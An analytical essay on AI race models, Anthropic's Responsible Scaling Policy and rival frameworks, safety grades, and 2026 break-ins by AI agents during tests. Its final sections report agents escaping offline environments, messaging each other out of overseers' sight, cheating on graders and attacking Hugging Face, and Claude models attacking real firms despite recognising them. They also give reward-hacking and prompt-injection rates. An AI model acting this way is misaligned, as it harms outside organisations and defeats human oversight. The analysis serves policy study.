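In an ordinary market, a firm stays out if it expects to lose money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that expected losses may not keep firms out of an AI race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and the risk of doom rises.

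Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they would expect to be better off if nobody achieved AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains similar reasoning about a race where coming second is very damaging. A disaster that strikes winner and loser alike does not affect the choice between racing and waiting, so making it worse does not make the firms more careful. This holds only if a firm's own decision hardly affects the probability of disaster, which is not the case for a developer well ahead of the others.

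The model also complicates the proposal to limit developers' computing power. More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses above the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms can pursue both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project might also help by giving private firms a reason to slow down.

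Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company asking for industry-wide rules need not be acting out of public spirit, since common limits relieve it of the pressure to cut safety. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that such a request must be regulatory capture, but it does not refute it. A selfish company could want a useful rule and also want it written so that new rivals cannot meet it.

### Can one careful company slow the others?

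Anthropic's race to the top works only if rivals respond to one firm's restraint by holding back too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model partly supports this idea, since in it a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down.

Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and reached a less encouraging answer. The paper models three developers during the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys all three businesses.

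When all three race, they put 50% of their computing power into this research, take 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one of them nearly stops, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same near-stop would lower it to 6%, so the developer acting alone achieves about a quarter of that reduction. Gan also shows that rivals may speed up in response to slight restraint if the prize is small compared with what every survivor keeps.

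The 6% comes from a rule that limits research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. No government has come close to demanding such a rule. If the rule may add no more than 12 months, the best one still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

In the same model, voluntary safety work also lowers the risk less than it otherwise would, because developers respond to safer conditions by racing harder. If every developer raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk during the race falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September, which provides for audits but lets each company choose its speed.

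The results depend heavily on the starting figures. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose the 50% he assumed. If the 75% is changed to 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk, from 25% to about 4%, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

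### When firms stop by themselves

Some models in the same tradition reach a more optimistic conclusion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms decide at every moment how fast to advance. Once the leading system exceeds what current safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this danger is small, they race. If it is moderate, both racing and a joint slowdown can be equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is large, the slowdown is an equilibrium and racing is not.

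Fear of ruin can thus restrain developers as a regulator would, at least when they recognise a danger and it threatens them too. It does not protect a hospital whose computers fail while the developer is unaffected. Faster progress in safety research also favours the slowdown, because a firm that waits can then expect to continue safely before long.

Each firm also has to know what its rival is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in. An outside body that could confirm who has stopped might help, even without the power to punish anyone.

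Competition may also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately first. A release shows everybody whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it is not. Since the two systems are built alike, each firm learns something from the other's release and may prefer to let its rival take the risk. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first firm to release gains a large advantage and when the systems are more alike. As the probability that a system is unsafe increases, firms go from releasing too early to experimenting too little. At very high risk, both firms wait, as they would if they acted together.

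Waiting for a rival to find an AI system's faults is sensible if the firm that made it can withdraw it without further harm. That is true of a shopping assistant, but not of a system that could help someone start an epidemic.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a developer should bear. A developer that collects a quarter of the benefits its system brings should pay for a quarter of the harm. Otherwise it will take more or less risk than is best for society. But this rule aligns the two firms' joint interests with society's, and each firm may still rush to beat the other. That leaves a case for direct regulation even where the courts work perfectly.

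### A standard works better than a waiting period

If the state steps in, it can require a certain level of safety or make developers wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares the two. Qi labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

Two firms develop a system whose quality improves with time. Better quality means less harm to society, but the first firm to release takes more than half the market. Everyone therefore gains something from waiting, yet each firm wants to release just before the other. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. Competition leads to a release at time 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64, in arbitrary units.

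A legal minimum quality set at the right level moves the release to 2.64, because releasing early no longer wins anything. A tax equal to the expected harm moves it only to 0.78, since the firms still want to be first. Voluntary commitments could move it to 2.40, but only if outsiders can see when a firm breaks one and the firm suffers for it, because firms ignore promises they can break without consequence.

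A compulsory waiting period meant to give people time for safety can make things worse. Suppose each firm must announce that its system is finished, stop working on it and wait 0.19 units of time before releasing it. The firms still want to release at 0.38, so they announce at 0.19, which halves their development time. The public gets the system at the same time as before, but on Qi's formula its quality is 17% of the maximum instead of 32%.

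This happens only if the firm is not allowed to improve the system while it waits, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first begins with the announcement. If developers can keep repairing the system, the delay improves it. The effect of the proposed waiting period between successive models would therefore depend on what developers are allowed to do during it. Qi acknowledges that a delay could also be worthwhile if reviewers used it to reject bad systems.

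His comparison favors minimum standards by assuming that a regulator can measure quality and knows the right level. Howell's main objection to early rules was that nobody knows that level. The comparison also assumes that a better system is always less harmful and that a perfect one does no harm. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, but a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous the better it works, so a regulator would have to set the standard for its safeguards rather than its general quality.

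Qi and Gan disagree about open models, which Zuckerberg regards as a protection. In Gan's model, if all developers publish every advance at once, nobody can get ahead, and they slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In Qi's, when a slower firm gives its model away, the leader rushes to earn what it can before prices fall. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, and he notes that real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. Qi's version looks closer to today's industry, where some developers release open-weight models and their rivals do not.

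### Weak rules in the wrong place

Most AI products involve several companies. A frontier developer trains a general model, and another company turns it into software for hospitals or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the second company can lower safety, even though that company knows the patients or customers.

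In their model, the general developer first invests in the performance and safety of its system. A specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them or for both. Imagine that, without any rule, the developer brings safety up to 4 points and the specialist adds another 2, making 6. The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 5. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 5 whatever happens, so it may stop at 2 and leave the rest of the work to the specialist. The finished product has 5 points of safety, one fewer than before the rule. (The points are invented for illustration.)

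The effect appears only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached by itself. For one common family of cost functions, Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies would have put some effort into performance and safety without a rule, at least one such rule backfires. A minimum that applies only to the general developer does not backfire.

Suitable minimum safety standards for both companies can leave both better off. The developer can then invest in safety without fearing that the specialist will rely on its work and do less. The benefit is the same as in the two-firm race above, although here the companies are partners, not rivals. The model has only one general developer, so it does not show what happens when several compete for the specialist's business. It also assumes that the specialist adds to safety, but adapting an AI model can damage its existing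 safeguards.

### What the formulas cannot supply

These models show which conditions would make rivalry dangerous, but not whether those conditions hold. The most obvious unknown is how much being first matters. If it matters half as much as Gan assumes, the racing developers put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The frequent changes at the top of the rankings suggest that a lead is worth less than in the winner-take-all models, but self-improving AI could make it worth far more, as Zuckerberg expects.

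As evidence of a race, Qi points to November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within about two weeks. His model predicts this clustering, but companies that buy similar chips and want to sell before the end of the year might also release at the same time without cutting any tests.

Estimates of the harm differ even more. Gan's version of the race model cannot explain why developers would devote half their computing power to research if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. AI researchers in the surveys he cites typically answered 5% to 10%. The figures are not directly comparable because the researchers were not asked to assume such rapid progress. Still, the model does not fit everyone's beliefs, and none of its probabilities is based on counts of actual accidents.

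The models also differ over who bears the risk that a careless firm creates. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only that firm does, whereas in Gan's model all developers do. But an epidemic or a cyberattack would also hurt many people who have no stake in any AI company. Qi and Armstrong's team count the safety gained by having fewer competitors, but leave out the danger Zuckerberg fears most, that one company, government or machine ends up with too much power.

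Finally, researchers do not know how much speed a developer gives up for safety. In an example from *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a blog series on modelling AI governance, this trade-off determines whether making computing power and other inputs more expensive increases or reduces safety. The measure increases safety if systems become much harder to secure as they grow more capable, but reduces it if they become only a little harder to secure. The post has no data on which is true. The trade-off probably also depends on the kind of harm, because protecting customers helps to sell a product, while protecting strangers may not. Meta's postponement of Muse, one of the few real observations available, mainly concerned customers.

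## Company safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

In the race models, one developer's restraint makes the whole field much safer only if its rivals hold back too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether they do, because it was the first safety framework from a major developer and Anthropic wrote it partly so that others would copy it. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped similar policies would become voluntary industry standards or shape later laws.

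### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2023) published the policy on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
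|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as advice on biological weapons that is too unreliable to use | Protection against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or shows early signs of copying itself and acting alone | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to defeat; expert testers must fail to get catastrophic help from the model |
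| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A pause is useful only if the developer notices the danger in time, and a model can become dangerous partway through training. Anthropic therefore planned to test each model whenever its effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which the model would reach the next level. If a model would reach that level at 6 units, for example, the warning should come from 1 unit onwards. A model tested just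 below 1 unit would give no warning, but Anthropic would test it again before it reached 4 units, well short of 6.

If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would resume training only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock away its trained parameters and consider deleting them.

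In a footnote, Anthropic also said that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. But it made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, and no outsider could enforce the company's promise to pause.

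### How the idea spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. The same report found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain because outsiders had done little to check compliance.

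Legislators also borrowed the idea of company safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and Europe.

The best evidence for a race to the top is that, in little more than two years, Anthropic's voluntary policy became common practice among its competitors and then a model for laws. But the British government was also asking developers for policies of this kind at around the same time, as Anthropic's response to that government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, acknowledges. Anthropic had taken the basic design from the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, who were developing it for wider use. OpenAI and Google may have been responding to Anthropic, to officials, or to both.

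### The same structure, different rules

These frameworks all list levels of risk and attach safeguards to each level. But they differ greatly in detail and strictness, and each company interprets its own. Gallagher describes what happened when some of the rules became inconvenient.

xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version included a precise limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%.

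Google's rule was less precise. The company promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a slower mode of Gemini 3 meant for hard problems, and its score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had also run further evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

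OpenAI's dispute that month was over the meaning of a sentence in its safety policy. The company had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the sentence appeared to require safeguards against such a model acting on its own aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording clear.

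Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on this subject, and none of these cases proves that a released model was unsafe, but they do show why precise rules are useful. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%, but the disputes with Google and OpenAI depended on what the companies had meant, and no independent body could settle them before release.

Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its scaling policy, to satisfy the law. Gallagher finds the framework much less detailed than the scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state therefore could not enforce Anthropic's more detailed promises, which remained in the scaling policy.

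### How competition changed the promises

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change and keeping its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Even so, this reverses the principle in Anthropic's 2023 footnote. A company whose safeguards are only slightly stricter than its weakest competitor's can still end up far below the level it once considered necessary.

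The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company loosened its policy in stages. In October 2024 it stopped requiring the sixfold safety margin and extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, for example that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

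Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now keeps one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. It says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay under certain conditions. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But it will wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are at that level and can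 all make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is level with Anthropic. Competition puts the most pressure on a company to cut safety in that situation, so an unconditional promise would have mattered most then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still had an appendix on competitors.

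### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is the problem in the two-firm model of the race: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new version, also in February. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The American government had lost interest in safety rules. Some of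 the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Gallagher quotes a less comfortable reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy: the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's own staff had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that it had could force a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable judgements.

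This is a serious argument against a promise that one company makes and polices alone, because a promise that would be very damaging to keep can corrupt the tests that are supposed to trigger it. But it also supports outside testing, which a company could adopt without dropping the promise. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if developers had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). This criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, because Anthropic endorsed California's law, but that law lets each company decide how strict its framework is.

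Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out a lot. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, but they need approval from the board and the trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, values such reports because they often contain things embarrassing or alarming for the developers, but he doubts that a law could stop a company from writing an empty one.

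The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some competitors later built similar ones. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. The policy therefore worked while compliance was affordable, and Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise before it had to make a large sacrifice to keep it.

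### Grading the developers

Public grades might strengthen the race to the top by showing customers and recruits which companies are ahead on safety. That is the stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which aims to create "reputational pressure" on nine companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on public information, along with a survey that only five companies completed. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

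No company received an A in any category. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores, which can be compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | F |

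OpenAI and Google moved closer to Anthropic, as a race to the top would predict, while xAI fell from a D to an F. The rises are small, and the later edition used more indicators, so they may not reflect real improvement. xAI's fall is more informative because a mandated standard would have to cover the weakest developer. Reputation seems to have had little effect on xAI, which did not answer the survey.

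The Future of Life Institute wants much stricter control of AI, and its choice of questions reflects its views. One of the six categories is existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, and the institute called the whole industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". Someone who thinks such threats are remote would give that category less weight. The report also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, the French developer that came last, replied that the method did not suit how it develops its models, which are open-weight. The index is a reasonable guide to which companies disclose more and have more elaborate policies, but a C+ does not mean that a company's models are fairly safe.

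In early December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 tests of how the models themselves behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test records how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. These attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3% of the time.

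A single grade for Google would hide the difference between those two results. But open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker too, which supports part of the index's ranking. Gray Swan developed some new tests with Nvidia, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself. One of Nvidia's models came last in the test with hidden instructions, following them 94.3% of the time.

### Do rivals still copy Anthropic?

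Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top is what recruits tell the companies they turned down. He adds that the race works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that a candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and the rival that hears about it then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits.

Axios reports that early in 2026 Anthropic lost Pentagon business because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Customers rewarded a refusal that was in the news for days, but it is less likely that many of them would notice a change to the sixfold margin in a testing procedure.

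Embedded evaluators are a recent example of copying. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, and OpenAI quickly followed. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but finds that neither company has given the evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In *AI #197* (thezvi), he describes OpenAI's version as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

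### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the other measures:

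- Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work on safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, and had limited the use of one model inside the company until it had done more tests.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones.

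Anthropic may extend the delay if it is unsatisfied with its progress by January. It took these costly steps without a promise that its rivals would do the same. It also went further than its policy clearly required, because Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which may not count as a significant lead.

The delay is smaller than it sounds, however. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that a few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress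 in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

The 14 days are also less than a quarter of the 60 or more that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. This fits the reasoning behind version 3.0, in which Anthropic does less by itself than it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more a common rule could demand.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the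 day of the announcement, although possibly for other reasons.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training after the summer's security breaches. Adler welcomed those pauses but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. His objection also applies to the November delay, because a rival that can't predict or check how long Anthropic will wait has little reason to wait with it.

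None of these steps addresses Mowshowitz's objection that copying Anthropic helps little while its own standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei answers that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. Since February, Anthropic's policy has not contained an unconditional answer to the objection either.

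Roger Dearnaley, another reader on LessWrong, offers the best defence of continuing. He supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it first and only 60% if a rival does, so Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but Dearnaley chose them as an illustration, and staff at every other developer can believe the same of their own company. He also treats the 80% as fixed, whereas Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic lowers everyone's chances by speeding up the race.

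## The breaches of 2026: rival developers, similar failures

Competition may limit the harm from a faulty model even when customers are careless and courts are lenient. If several developers build different models, a fault in one may be absent from the others, so the damage stays contained and a rival can notice the problem. Zuckerberg relies on this idea when he warns against developers that keep powerful models to themselves. Investors buy shares in many companies for a similar reason, although this protects them only if the shares don't all fall at once.

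Between April and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to training runs in May. OpenAI meant many of its agents to work separately and offline, but on 12 May one left a note for others in shared software, and on 26 May one reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software, but the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. They closed several security holes and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes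 these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The tests measured how well models could attack software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on the internet and then inside Hugging Face's systems. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Another paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after a fellow agent posted the word "GO".

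Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A model can evidently do serious harm to outsiders while pursuing only a good score.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Three days later it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and the company identified itself as responsible on 21 July.

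Someone other than the developer therefore caught the attack first, by six days, which is partly what the argument from variety predicts. But Hugging Face was the victim, not a rival developer, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company could not tell whose model was behind the attack.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into three organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

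Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was wrong, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about how the tests were set up. Claude was looking for secret information hidden on another machine and treated real systems as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

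- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and did not stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software, which 15 real systems ran. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
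- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after working out that the company was real.

Anthropic sees the third case as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but admits that three unplanned incidents are too few to establish it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-ins | 11 to 13 July 2026, at Hugging Face | From April 2026, at three organisations |
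| Who discovered them | Hugging Face; OpenAI noticed six days after Hugging Face had cut off access | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Delay before the developer's public disclosure | 10 days | At least three months for the earliest |
| Stated cause | Agents that cheated and would not give up, unknown software flaws, missing safeguards | A test environment left open to the internet by mistake |

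### How similar were the failures?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were quite unlike OpenAI's because OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, whereas Claude used access that was already open, after receiving false information. It therefore describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This distinction is fair for most of the runs, but it is a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

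The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Meta's case brings the count to three of the five leading American developers, which is still a small sample. A company that searches 141,006 test runs will also find more incidents than a company that does not look, so the number of known incidents is weak evidence of which developer is the most careless.

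Still, the two companies made some of the same choices. To measure what their models could do, both tested them without the full safeguards they put on public products. Both relied on the test environment to contain the models, and neither watched the tests closely enough. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

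People made these decisions, which could have led to trouble even if the models had been completely different. Having several developers offers little protection if they all follow the same testing practice. Outside testing firms might also spread mistakes, since one firm can set up tests for several developers.

Having several developers helped in one respect, because Anthropic found its breaches only after OpenAI had published its own. But this depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish, and OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The organisations that Claude entered in the spring noticed nothing, so they could not have publicised those breaches as Hugging Face did.

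### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Containment also depends on the models themselves. If they share blind spots, an attack or a misunderstanding that makes one fail will often make the others fail, and one developer's model will be poor at checking a rival's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections of test results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

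More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller collection, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than similarly accurate models from different companies. In the larger collection, the difference was about 7 points. Buying from different suppliers therefore reduced the shared errors somewhat, but most remained.

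Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With the real models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure shared mistakes alone, but it shows how little choice 20 separate employers might offer.

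Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap is 82%. In its simplest form, the measure they built on is:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

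If the two models are in fact right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. They then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

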